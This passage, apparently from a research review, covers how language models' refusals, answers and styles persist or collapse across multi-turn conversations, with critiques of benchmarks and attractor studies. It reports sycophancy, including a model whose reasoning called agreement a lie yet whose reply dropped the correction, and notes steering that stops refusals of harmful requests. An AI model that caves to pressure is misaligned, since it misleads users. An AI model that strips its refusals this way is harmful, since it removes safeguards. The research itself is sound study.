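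However, this control doesn't isolate the influence of the model's own reply, because the preceding *question* still varies. If Llama refuses a question about locks after refusing one about burglary, but answers it after answering one about carpentry, the burglary question could have caused the second refusal even without the first. In their limitations section, Simhi and colleagues write that the correlation "does not strictly demonstrate causality". The lay summary of *Old Habits Die Hard* on the conference website is much less cautious, stating that previous responses "confine the LLM's internal state to a specific region".

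### The same question after a different history

To find out whether a model's own behaviour persists, a researcher would keep all the user's messages fixed and change only the model's earlier replies. She could choose pairs of borderline requests and sample replies to the earlier request until she has both a refusal and an answer. She would then fork the session, continue each version with the same later request, and sample perhaps 20 replies. For $n$ pairs, the effect is

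$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[P(\text{refuse}\mid q_i, R_i) - P(\text{refuse}\mid q_i, A_i)\Big]$$

where $q_i$ is the later request, $R_i$ is the history with the refusal and $A_i$ is the otherwise identical history with the answer. This is the same difference that the second eigenvalue measures, except that the user's messages can no longer contribute to it. Running the experiment with related and unrelated pairs would also show whether a change of topic really weakens persistence.

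She could use the same sessions to test whether persistence depends on the part of the activations that distinguishes refusals from other replies. In the version with the earlier refusal, she would keep the text the same but remove that part from the activations over the refusal. If $\Delta$ shrinks much more than it does after an equally large change in another direction, persistence depends on that part. If $\Delta$ stays the same, the angle is probably a by-product of the difference between refusing and answering.

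Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) have already done the behavioural half of this for errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, they gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the user named words one at a time. They replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at a fixed later turn. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the next number correctly, even if the previous total was wrong.

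Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more errors into the history, and this happened in larger models too. Models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by the earlier errors, so persistence of this kind isn't inevitable.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) added 10 to a counter in a model's own earlier output. The model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs, but when every later message included the correct value, it recovered within two steps each time. A competent bookkeeper would also continue from the last recorded number, so this shows reliance on a record rather than a habit of making mistakes. Sinha and colleagues' scoring rules out reliance on a record as an explanation for their results.

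Models may also copy a particular wrong answer. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when seven open models answered difficult multiple-choice questions incorrectly, more than 75% of their wrong choices repeated an error already in the context. If the context contained one of three possible wrong options, a third of the wrong choices would match it by chance. The figure combines errors from the user with errors from the assistant, so some of the repetition may be deference to the user.

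Persistence can also depend on the instructions. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), nine models wrote a controller's side of radio exchanges. Under one overly detailed prompt, a bare acknowledgement made another more likely, and performance collapsed. Replacing the models' earlier replies with the real controllers' transmissions restored performance. Under the simpler prompts, this replacement made no noticeable difference.

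An obvious remedy is to delete old turns. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* proposes periodically clearing the history while keeping recent information, and training models to prefer the responses they give after shorter histories. This should help when a model imitates its earlier replies for no good reason, but it could hurt when those replies contain useful work, such as the drafts of Python functions mentioned earlier.

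In the closest experiment on refusal, models did not consistently repeat their earlier behaviour. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models on the same final request after different openings. After refusing a larger version of the request, some models were more likely to comply than when asked directly, and others were less likely. All nine were less likely to comply if they had just answered a harmless question, the opposite of what we would expect if answering one request made a model more likely to answer the next.

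The openings differ in both the user's request and the model's reply, so Jordan's results don't measure $\Delta$ either. A user who retreats to a smaller request has also made a concession, and all nine models complied less after refusing a request on an unrelated topic than after refusing the larger request. But the reversal between models is hard to reconcile with a general rule that one refusal leads to another.

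## Resistance: how much pressure it takes to change an answer

Resistance can be observed only when something pushes the model to change its answer. Researchers measure at least four different things and call them all resistance. The examples here are invented.

| What the model holds on to | Example | What counts as giving way |
|---|---|---|
| Its refusal of a request | A user asks four times for help reading a partner's private messages | The model helps |
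| A factual claim | A user insists that 91 is prime | The model agrees |
| An assigned role | A developer tells the model to argue for nuclear power, and the user keeps disagreeing | The model drops its side of the argument |
| Its default behaviour, after a disturbance | A user withdraws a false claim and asks the question again | The model still favours the false answer |

More resistance isn't always better. A model should change a factual claim when it gets new evidence, but it should keep arguing for a side it was assigned in a debate. A model that changes slowly may also do well while the user is pushing but badly afterwards, when it should return to normal. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) shows this with agents that had an artificial mood. Strong inertia protected the persona against abrupt shifts, but at the highest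 setting the mood never recovered within the dialogue, even after the speakers had made up. Because the researchers built the inertia in, the result shows that resisting pressure can conflict with recovering afterwards, but not that it does in ordinary models.

### Counting turns until a flip

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a benchmark of 500 five-turn conversations. In 100, the model defends an assigned side in a debate. In 200, the user's question assumes a stereotype, and in the other 200, the question assumes something false. GPT-4o judges whether each reply keeps to the expected position.

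Let $y_t$ be 1 if the reply at turn $t$ keeps to that position and 0 if it doesn't, and let $F$ be the first turn at which $y_t$ is 0. The two measures, averaged over conversations, are

$$\text{Turn-of-Flip} = \mathbb{E}[F - 1], \qquad \text{Number-of-Flip} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=2}^{5}\mathbf{1}(y_t \neq y_{t-1})\right]$$

A conversation without a flip counts as 5 for Turn-of-Flip. (The formula in the paper gives $F$ itself, but one model scored 0.83, which is impossible for a turn number that starts at 1. The results make sense as the number of turns the model held out.) Here is the Turn-of-Flip for four of the 17 models:

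| Model | Assigned side | Stereotype | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 2.73 | 2.92 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 3.25 | 2.36 | 1.86 |

GPT-4o defended its assigned side 1.4 turns longer than Gemma did, but Gemma held out against stereotypes 1.1 turns longer than GPT-4o. The user pushes differently in each setting, which could make every model give in sooner in one than in the other, but this less easily explains why the order of the models changes. A single resistance score that ranked one of these two models above the other would be wrong for one of the settings.

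The false-premise scores also mix resistance with knowledge, because a model may accept a false premise out of ignorance. Hong and colleagues took cases where models had failed to correct the premise and asked them directly whether it was true or false. The models called it false in 51–75% of cases. Hong and colleagues conclude that most of the failures were sycophancy, but guessing would give about 50%, so the lower end of that range is weak evidence.

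In the debates scored by Number-of-Flip, the user sends the same message every time, disagreeing with the model's argument. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed sides an average of 2.63 times out of a possible four, while a model choosing sides by coin toss at each turn would average two. I suspect that it often gave in to the latest disagreement, so that after it had adopted the user's side, the next "I do not agree" made it switch back.

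Two invented sessions about the number 91 show what Turn-of-Flip leaves out:

| Turn | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not prime | Not prime |
| 2 | Not prime | Not prime |
| 3 | Prime | Prime |
| 4 | Not prime, with an apology for the slip | Prime |
| 5 | Not prime | Prime, with a false proof |
| Turns held before the flip | 2 | 2 |
| Number of flips | 2 | 1 |

Both sessions have the same Turn-of-Flip, although one model recovers and the other, in session B, ends up defending the error. Number-of-Flip ranks them in the wrong order, because a lower count is supposed to be better and session B has the lower count. Also reporting the last answer or the share of correct turns would fix this.

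Neither measure distinguishes firmness from stubbornness. *FIGS* (2026), a newer benchmark, criticises SYCON-Bench because the user in that benchmark never offers a valid reason to change an answer. A model that ignored every argument, good or bad, would get a perfect score in the debates. To measure resistance to pressure rather than resistance to all arguments, a researcher also needs matched conversations in which the user has a good argument and the model should change its answer.

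Other researchers measure how accuracy falls as a user keeps challenging the model's answers. In *TRUTH DECAY*, Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) asked three small models multiple-choice questions and then challenged their answers one, three or seven times. On difficult academic questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 29% after one challenge, 6% after three and 5% after seven. Guessing among the ten options would give about 10%, so the pressure drove the model away from correct answers rather than just making it answer at random. Telling the model not to agree with users merely because they said something didn't help. Its accuracy was still 5% after seven challenges.

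In the reported results, Claude Haiku changed up to 50% of its initially wrong answers and about 10% of its initially correct ones. If we counted only changed answers, a model would therefore look less resistant just because it knew less.

### Twenty-five turns with a persistent user

Five fixed messages may be too few to test current models. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) took its stereotypes and false premises from the same two sources as SYCON-Bench, but had another model play a confidently mistaken user for up to 25 turns. The simulated user had to answer each reply with a new argument. A judge scored every reply from 4 (firmly correct) to 0 (*collapse*, in which the tested model asserts the user's premise as a general truth), and the conversation ended at the first collapse.

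The table gives the percentage of 100 questions of each kind on which the model had collapsed.

| Model | False premise, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-premise figures include 2–8% of questions on which the model never stated the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its results may be biased. A human who labelled 100 of the turns agreed with its verdict on 88% of them.

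Tang and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy, which is plainly right if users push for that long. But the table doesn't show that models become more likely to give in as the pressure continues. Its percentages are cumulative, so they rise with the length of the conversation even if every turn carries the same risk. Testing for a change in risk requires the share of surviving answers that collapse at each turn. For GPT-5.6 Terra on false premises, 98 answers survived turn 1, 75 survived turn 5 and 35 survived turn 25, a loss of about 6.5% per turn up to turn 5 and 3.7% per turn after it. The average risk per turn was also lower after turn 5 for the other three models, although Gemini's rose sharply between turns 6 and 10 before it fell.

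Pressure may have a cumulative effect even if the risk of the model changing its answer falls over the conversation. The answers that last longest are probably the ones with the highest initial confidence, which could hide the effect. To separate the effect of repeated pressure from that of initial confidence, a researcher could fork the conversations and send the same challenge at turn 3 in one branch and at turn 20 in another.

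All four models resisted stereotypes better than false premises, whereas most models in SYCON-Bench resisted false premises better. The newer models and the different simulated user may explain part of this, but the two tests also define failure differently. A model fails in SYCON-Bench if it doesn't challenge the stereotype, while in SPINE it has to assert the stereotype itself. A polite reply that avoids the subject could therefore fail in SYCON-Bench and pass in SPINE.

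Where the tested models' written reasoning was available, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the collapses analysed, depending on the model and setting. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that agreeing with the user would be a lie and that it would add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model chooses to please the user. It is good evidence that the correct answer was still available to the model, but it doesn't show what caused the reply, since the written reasoning is also text the model generates. A researcher would have to edit the reasoning to find out how much the reply depends on it.

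### Shifts that nobody asked for

In these tests, a user wants the model to be wrong. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, also studied what happens when the model only reads. They asked a model for its position, gave it a task that filled the context, and asked again. In some versions of the task, another model debated it or tried to persuade it for ten rounds. In others, the model being tested read up to 80,000 words by political and historical authors or did its own research online.

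They measured both what the model said it believed and what it did, such as which tool it chose when each tool implied a position. The debates and persuasion were about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and the reading was about political issues. Each figure is the percentage of positions that changed.

| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated | Reading: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
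| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |

Among these four, GPT-5 changed its stated position most often in debates and Claude Sonnet 4 most often after reading. Grok 4, which took part only in the reading and research tasks, changed 27.2% of its stated positions after reading. In debates, GPT-5's stated positions changed about twice as often as Claude's, but the two models' behaviour changed equally often. Comparing only their stated positions would therefore wrongly suggest a difference in behaviour.

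In the persuasion experiments, stated positions changed early, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation went from two rounds to ten. A Turn-of-Flip based on stated positions would miss the later change in behaviour.

I don't think a rate of 54.7% by itself shows that something is wrong with GPT-5. A thoughtful person might change their mind about a moral dilemma after ten rounds of argument. The percentages also include any answers that would have changed if the researchers had just asked the question twice. The results from reading are more troubling in practice, because people who give a model a long document to summarise don't intend to change its answers about politics.

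### Getting back to normal

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested whether a model returns to its usual answer after the pressure stops. In each conversation, the user pushed a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with increasing insistence, then asked the model to ignore this and answer factually. The main measure compares the probability of the wrong answer $w$ afterwards with its probability in a fresh conversation:

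$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}}(w) - p_{\text{fresh}}(w)$$

Shnaidman calls this gap *hysteresis*, a term from physics for an effect that remains after its cause has gone. The experiment tested seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks. The average gap after the request to ignore the pressure was 0.30.

A model that resists pressure better does not necessarily recover from it better. On questions about common misconceptions, pressure raised the probability of the wrong answer to 83% for Mistral-7B and 93% for Qwen2.5-14B. After the reset, that probability was still 35% for Mistral but only 11% for Qwen, close to Qwen's 8% in a fresh conversation. Qwen recovered less well on harder academic questions, where the probability was still 36% after the reset.

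Having the user admit being wrong did not help much. Only 2 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark then met Shnaidman's strict standard for full recovery, which requires five measures to be close to their original values. Deleting the conversation restored all 14, but that was guaranteed because it removed the pressure from the model's input, so partial deletion is more informative. In the five worst cases, the average gap fell from 0.46 with the full history to 0.41 without the most insistent message and 0.28 with only the mildest one.

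The deleted turns contained the model's replies as well as the user's messages. Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the pressure from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answers. The same design as the experiment on $\Delta$ for refusals in the previous section, with fixed user messages and varied replies, would separate the two.

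### Refusal as a direction

Researchers looking inside models first made progress on refusals. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that in each chat model they studied, one direction in the activations largely controlled whether the model refused. They computed this direction as a difference between average activations, much like the Assistant Axis. Changing activations along it could make the model refuse harmless requests or stop it from refusing harmful ones.

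*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later complicated this. It computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons, because the model lacks an ability, and because the request is unclear. The directions differed, though related kinds of refusal had similar ones. Steering along any of them still had much the same effect, which the paper attributes to a core of features that all the kinds share.

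A direction for refusal in a model's activations might make it possible to measure resistance before the model complies. If the activations move along this direction towards the point where the model usually complies, its resistance is falling even though every reply is still a refusal. But the experiments used single requests, so they don't establish how ordinary conversation moves the activations along the direction, or how much movement is equivalent to one more message from the user.

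### Adding up context and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compared the effects of text and steering on the same scale. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say certain statements, such as ones that fit a person who believes life has no meaning. The model normally rejects that persona. They then varied the number of earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered as the persona would (up to 128) and the strength of steering towards the persona.

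Their formula starts from Bayes' rule. Let $c$ be the persona, $c'$ anything else, and $x$ the text in the context. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The left side is the *log odds* of the persona, which are zero when the probability is 50%. The first term on the right is how likely the persona was before any examples, and the second is the evidence from the examples. If each example added equal evidence, the second term would grow in proportion to their number $N$. Earlier studies had found that it grows more slowly, so Bigelow and colleagues use $N^{1-\alpha}$. They also assume that steering with strength $m$ adds a fixed amount per unit, whatever the text. This gives

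$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\log o}}$$

where $o$ is the odds and $p$ the probability of an answer that fits the persona. The constant $b$ is the starting point, while $a$ and $\gamma$ are the weights of steering and examples. The probability reaches 50% when the number of examples is

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With invented constants $a = 2$, $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula gives these probabilities:

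| Examples in context | No steering | Steering at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 9 | 5% | 27% |
| 25 | 27% | 73% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |
| 81 | 95% | 99% |

Without steering, the model would reach 50% after 36 examples, and with one unit of steering it would do so after 16. One unit of steering therefore has the same effect as going from 16 examples to 36. The refusal experiments don't provide a comparable way to express an intervention inside the model as an amount of conversation.

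Bigelow and colleagues estimated the formula's four constants for each of five personas, then predicted the results at steering strengths they had left out of the fitting. The average correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the crossover points $N^*$. The left-out strengths mostly lay between ones used for fitting, which made the test easier. Because the constants describe averages over many contexts, the formula predicts how much text it typically takes to change the model's answer, not the turn at which it will change in a particular conversation.

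The good fit supports the claim that examples and steering add up in log odds. It is weaker evidence that the model has beliefs which it updates by Bayes' rule, because the formula is also a logistic regression with two predictors, and other mechanisms could produce the same sum. The result also has limits, since very strong steering stopped having a regular effect, steering worked in only one or a few layers, and in some other models, including phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect.

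In a conversation, the user's messages differ in force, so each would need its own weight. In the invented session about 91, for example, the four probabilities of a "yes" (1%, 4%, 35% and 80%) are −4.6, −3.2, −0.6 and +1.4 in log odds. The first objection raised the probability by 3 percentage points and the last demand by 45, but in log odds the increases are 1.4 and 2.0. The apparent sudden collapse at turn 4 is the end of a fairly steady movement that began at turn 2.

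### Is a behaviour harder to leave than to enter?

In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, pushing the model into a behaviour and pushing it out again follow the same curve. Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper in the philosophy of science, proposes a test for whether leaving is harder. For a mode of behaviour $M$, such as refusing or writing formally, the *asymmetry coefficient* is

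$$A(M, \gamma) = \frac{R_{\text{out}}(\gamma)}{R_{\text{in}}(\gamma)}$$

Here $R_{\text{in}}$ is the weakest steering that brings the model into the mode within a fixed stretch of text, and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the weakest that gets it out. A probe determines whether the model is in the mode. Kelly's $\gamma$ is the strength of the steering and is unrelated to the $\gamma$ in the previous formula. Since $R$ is already a minimum strength, it isn't clear what $\gamma$ adds, and a researcher could leave it out.

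The coefficient should help to separate four explanations of why a mode lasts:

| Kelly's name for the account | Why the mode lasts | Expected coefficient | How the model leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive conditioning | The text so far makes similar text likely | About 1 | Smoothly |
| Training-distribution asymmetry | Training rewarded entering the mode more than leaving it | Above 1, but only for modes shaped by safety training, such as refusal | Smoothly, with more effort |
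| Autoregressive inertia | Each new piece of text in the mode reinforces it | Above 1 | By gradual decay |
| Trajectory dynamics | The mode is a stable region of the activations with a barrier around it | Above 1 even for neutral modes, such as formality | Hardly at all, then suddenly |

Kelly presents the coefficient as a proposal and reports no measurements. To measure it for formality, a researcher could take 100 conversations, replay each with formal and with casual assistant replies, and find a direction that separates the two. She would steer the casual versions towards formality and the formal versions away from it, increasing the strength in small steps until half of the sampled continuations had changed style. The coefficient is the ratio of the two strengths. People or a judge model should also rate the style, in case the probe is measuring something else. This is a real danger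 with refusal, because Zhao and colleagues, whom Kelly cites, found separate representations for recognising a harmful request and for refusing it.

The measurement would need to account for how far the model starts from the 50% threshold. If steering adds a fixed amount to the log odds per unit of strength, the strength needed to reach 50% depends only on that distance. Suppose the log odds of formal writing are −2 in the casual conversations and +6 in the formal ones. Leaving the formal style then takes three times as much steering as entering it, so the coefficient is 3 even though there is no barrier and steering works equally well in both directions. Kelly's expectation of about 1 under plain conditioning holds only if both starting points are equally far from the threshold.

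The same arithmetic can make a steady effect look like a sudden exit. Starting from log odds of +6, steering that removes 3 units lowers the probability of formal writing only from 99.8% to 95%, but removing another 3 lowers it to 50%. Kelly anticipates the objection that an uneven probability curve could produce asymmetry, and replies that only a barrier would produce little change followed by an abrupt one. I doubt anyone could distinguish a barrier from a steady effect on a plot of probabilities at a few widely spaced steering strengths. Plotting log odds would help, because an additive effect would then appear as a straight line and a barrier as a jump.

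Measured resistance also depends on how much text the model generates before the change is assessed. Kelly describes a finding by McKenzie and colleagues that large models sometimes return to their task while the steering is still on. A model could therefore count as having left the mode after 50 tokens but not after 500.

Kelly regards path dependence as the strongest single test, but it can't separate the four accounts in the way Kelly hopes. In the test, two conversations reach the same state by different routes, and under trajectory dynamics the state is harder to leave after one route than after the other, even when the contexts match. But if the contexts match token for token, the activations match too, so the route can't make a difference unless the software has kept cached results from text processed while steering was on. If the contexts match only in length, meaning or probe score,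 the remaining differences in wording could explain the result without any barrier. Path dependence could still be a useful description of how models behave.

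## Attractors: whether conversations settle into fixed patterns

An *attractor* is a state, or a repeating series of states, that a process reaches from many starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. A marble released anywhere in a bowl settles at the bottom and returns there after a nudge. A marble on a flat table also comes to rest, but after a nudge it stays in its new place, so no point on the table is an attractor.

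The term comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of processes that apply the same rule over and over. The *state* $s_t$ is everything that affects what happens next, and the *update rule* $F$ gives the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t)$$

An attractor can be a *fixed point* (a state that the rule leaves unchanged) or a *limit cycle* (a loop of states that the process repeats). Its *basin* is the set of starting states that lead to it. Language models sample their replies, so claims about their attractors have to be about probabilities.

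The full state of a conversation is its context. This grows with every turn, so a conversation can't return to an earlier state unless the software drops old text. A claim about attractors must therefore be about some summary of the state, such as the topic of the latest message. Two conversations on the same topic can have different contexts, so they may continue differently.

Three kinds of evidence together would show an attractor in conversations:

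- Conversations with clearly different openings reach the same pattern.
- They stay in it when they continue.
- They come back to it after a small disturbance, such as an unrelated message.

A common ending needn't be an attractor. Many customer-service chats end with thanks because the problem is solved, but if the customer then asks about a refund, the chat turns to the refund. Repetition within one conversation isn't enough to show an attractor either. A model that has written the same closing line five times will probably write it a sixth time, but other conversations may repeat different lines, and a new subject may stop the repetition permanently.

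### Two copies of Claude

The best-known claim of an attractor comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report Anthropic released with the model in May 2025. It describes conversations between two copies of the model. The opening instructions set no task and told the copies, for example, that they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or nearly empty messages.

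Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. These are some of the results:

| Word or emoji | Share of conversations | Average uses per conversation | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "consciousness" | 100% | 95.7 | 553 |
| "dance" | 99% | 60.0 | 531 |
| "eternal" | 99.5% | 53.8 | 342 |
| Folded hands | 42.5% | 13.1 | 136 |
| Spiral | 16.5% | 15.0 | 2,725 |

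Few ordinary conversations contain "eternal" even once, so these conversations had a lot in common. But the averages can mislead. An average of 15 spirals per conversation means about 3,000 across all 200, and one conversation contained 2,725 of them. The counts also cover whole transcripts, so they don't show the order of the themes or how many conversations reached the last stage.

Accounts differ on how many conversations went through the full sequence. Kyle Fish, who set up the experiments at Anthropic, recalled in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all of them went from consciousness to gratitude to something like bliss. Ko and Geiping, in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, report that more than 90% followed the full sequence. The system card, however, gives 90–100% only for the early discussions of consciousness, and "most" for the spiritual stage.

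Anthropic called the ending a "spiritual bliss" attractor. The conversations all had similar openings, so they are limited evidence that conversations with a wide range of openings would end the same way. Openings varied more in automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. Most of these tests did not reach the same state within 50 turns, but about 13% did. In one of those, the model began by planning a criminal network and ended with lines about a gateless gate.

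When the copies of the model could end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, usually after expressing gratitude but before discussing anything spiritual. The spiritual ending may therefore depend on the copies having to continue when they have nothing left to discuss. No one deliberately disrupted these conversations, so they don't show whether a conversation would return to spiritual themes after leaving them.

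Conversations between later Claude models end differently. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic ran 200 such conversations with each of several models. The spiritual ending appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 and in none between copies of models from the 4.5 generation onward. 66% of Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57% of Opus 4.6's shrank to exchanges of single emoji, while 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in a coherent but circular discussion of how to stop. If these endings are attractors, they are specific to particular trained models rather than general to conversations between language models.

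A conversation may settle into a pattern even without a second model. When a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only "hi", it typically wrote increasingly elaborate stories for 50 to 100 turns before its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". The user's messages never changed, so the user can't have encouraged the escalation by matching it.

### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, studied a process with a much simpler state. They asked a model to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The model saw only the latest version, so the state was a single text $T_n$, and the update rule was $T_{n+1} = P(T_n)$, where $P$ is paraphrasing.

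The texts tended to alternate between two forms. In one example, GPT-4o mini described the filibuster as a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9. To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each text with the one two rounds earlier:

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{1}{M-2}\sum_{n=1}^{M-2} d(T_n, T_{n+2})$$

Here $M$ is the number of rounds and $d$ is the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If every text matches the one two rounds earlier, $\tau$ is 1. On English sentences, $\tau$ was 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B.

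A high $\tau$ alone doesn't establish a cycle, because a text that had stopped changing would also score 1. But Wang and colleagues compared every round with every other, and found that even-numbered rounds resembled each other more than they resembled odd-numbered ones. With a prompt that demanded more variety, the average distance was 0.33 between texts two rounds apart and 0.68 between a text and its direct paraphrase.

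The task helps to explain the cycle, because a paraphrase has to differ from its input and the previous text is already a good paraphrase of the current one. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and asked for something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps. The attractor therefore depends partly on what the model is shown and asked to do at each step.

They also disturbed the process by changing 5% of the text after every round. $\tau$ fell from 0.77 with no changes to 0.73 with synonyms, 0.66 with random insertions or deletions, and 0.62 with swapped words. Switching at random among four prompts, or alternating among four models, did not remove the cycle either.

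This is good evidence that alternation survives interference. It is less clear that the texts return to the *same* two forms, because $\tau$ would also be high if a disturbance had moved the process to a different pair. A researcher could test this by making one change, letting the model continue undisturbed, and comparing the later texts with the original pair. Starting from several human paraphrases of the same sentence would show how wide the basin of attraction is.

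### Debates between models

Ko and Geiping's June 2026 study is closer to ordinary conversation because the models kept the whole history. Two models debated each of 20 topics, such as zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns. One was assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. The debaters were either copies of the same model (*self-play*) or two different models (*mixed play*).

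The paper describes trajectories in a "latent space" produced by SBERT, a separate embedding model that turned each message into 384 numbers. This is a behavioural study because the trajectories can be computed from the transcripts alone, without the models' own activations. To reduce the influence of subject matter, the researchers subtracted the average vector for each topic.

In self-play, different models' messages started in a shared region of this space and moved apart over the turns. The pattern was similar when the models had no assigned side and when the researchers repeated some debates with different random seeds. A fixed writing style would not explain the growing separation.

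A judge model classified 6.5% of the argumentative content in Claude Haiku 4.5's first three turns as comments on the conversation itself, compared with 48% in its last three. In GPT-4o mini's debates, social remarks with no argument rose from 1.5% to 51%, and the final turns often consisted of mutual praise.

Mixed pairs influenced each other unequally. For a given topic, let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the vectors for each model's last message in self-play, and $m_A$ the vector for model A's last message when it debates B. The pull on A is

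$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

A pull of 0 means that A has not moved towards B's usual endpoint, and 1 means that it has moved the full distance in that direction. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67. Ko and Geiping call GPT-4.1 nano especially malleable, but its only partner in the reported pairs was GPT-4o mini. All five of Claude Haiku's partners moved further towards it than it moved towards them, although the difference with Qwen 3.5 was small enough to be due to chance.

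These values are hard to interpret because the pull tends to be positive even when the partner has no influence. If A's self-play endpoint happens to be unusually far from B, A's next debate will probably end closer to B whoever the partner is. The same random variation in $s_A$ enters both brackets of the formula, so it doesn't average out. Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the variation between repeated runs on one topic, and $D$ the distance between the models' average endpoints on that topic. Without any influence, the expected pull is roughly

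$$\alpha_0 \approx \frac{v_A}{D^2 + v_A + v_B}$$

If $D^2$, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are equal, this is already 0.33. Repeating A's self-play with new random seeds would provide the right baseline.

The influence on conversational habits is easier to interpret because it is a simple difference between mixed play and self-play. On average, the share of a partner's content that commented on the conversation was 15 percentage points higher when the partner debated Claude Haiku than when it debated itself. In one debate about a phone ban, Claude Haiku asked whether the two sides had really tested their agreement, and Gemini Flash Lite began to analyse the conversation in the same way.

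### What the basin score measures

Ko and Geiping support the idea of separate basins with a score. For each model, they took the last self-play message on every topic, found the closest other model, and divided the average squared distance between the two sets by the first model's own spread:

$$S(A) = \frac{d^2(A,B)}{W_A}$$

The spread $W_A$ is the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their centre. All eight models in this analysis scored above 1, between 1.50 and 4.08, which the paper interprets as evidence that each basin is separate from its nearest neighbour.

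The following check is this report's own calculation and does not appear in the paper. The average squared distance from any fixed point to a set equals the set's spread plus the squared distance from the point to the set's centre. Applying this rule to each endpoint of A, and then averaging over all of them, gives

$$d^2(A,B) = W_A + W_B + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B\rVert^2$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centres. Dividing by $W_A$ gives

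$$S(A) = 1 + \frac{W_B}{W_A} + \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A}$$

The score therefore exceeds 1 for any realistic data, whether or not the models differ. Two identical sets score 2. If both sets contain just −1 and 1, each has a spread of 1, and the four squared distances between their members are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2.

Appendix C of the paper also gives a score based on centres, which is the basin score minus 1, and an F-ratio, which is the variation among the models' centres divided by the spread of one model's endpoints. The fourth and fifth columns of this table come from the calculation above, and the others come from the paper.

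| Model | Basin score | Centre-based score | Part due to the rival's spread | Part due to distance between centres | F-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 3.08 | 1.99 | 1.09 | 4.10 |
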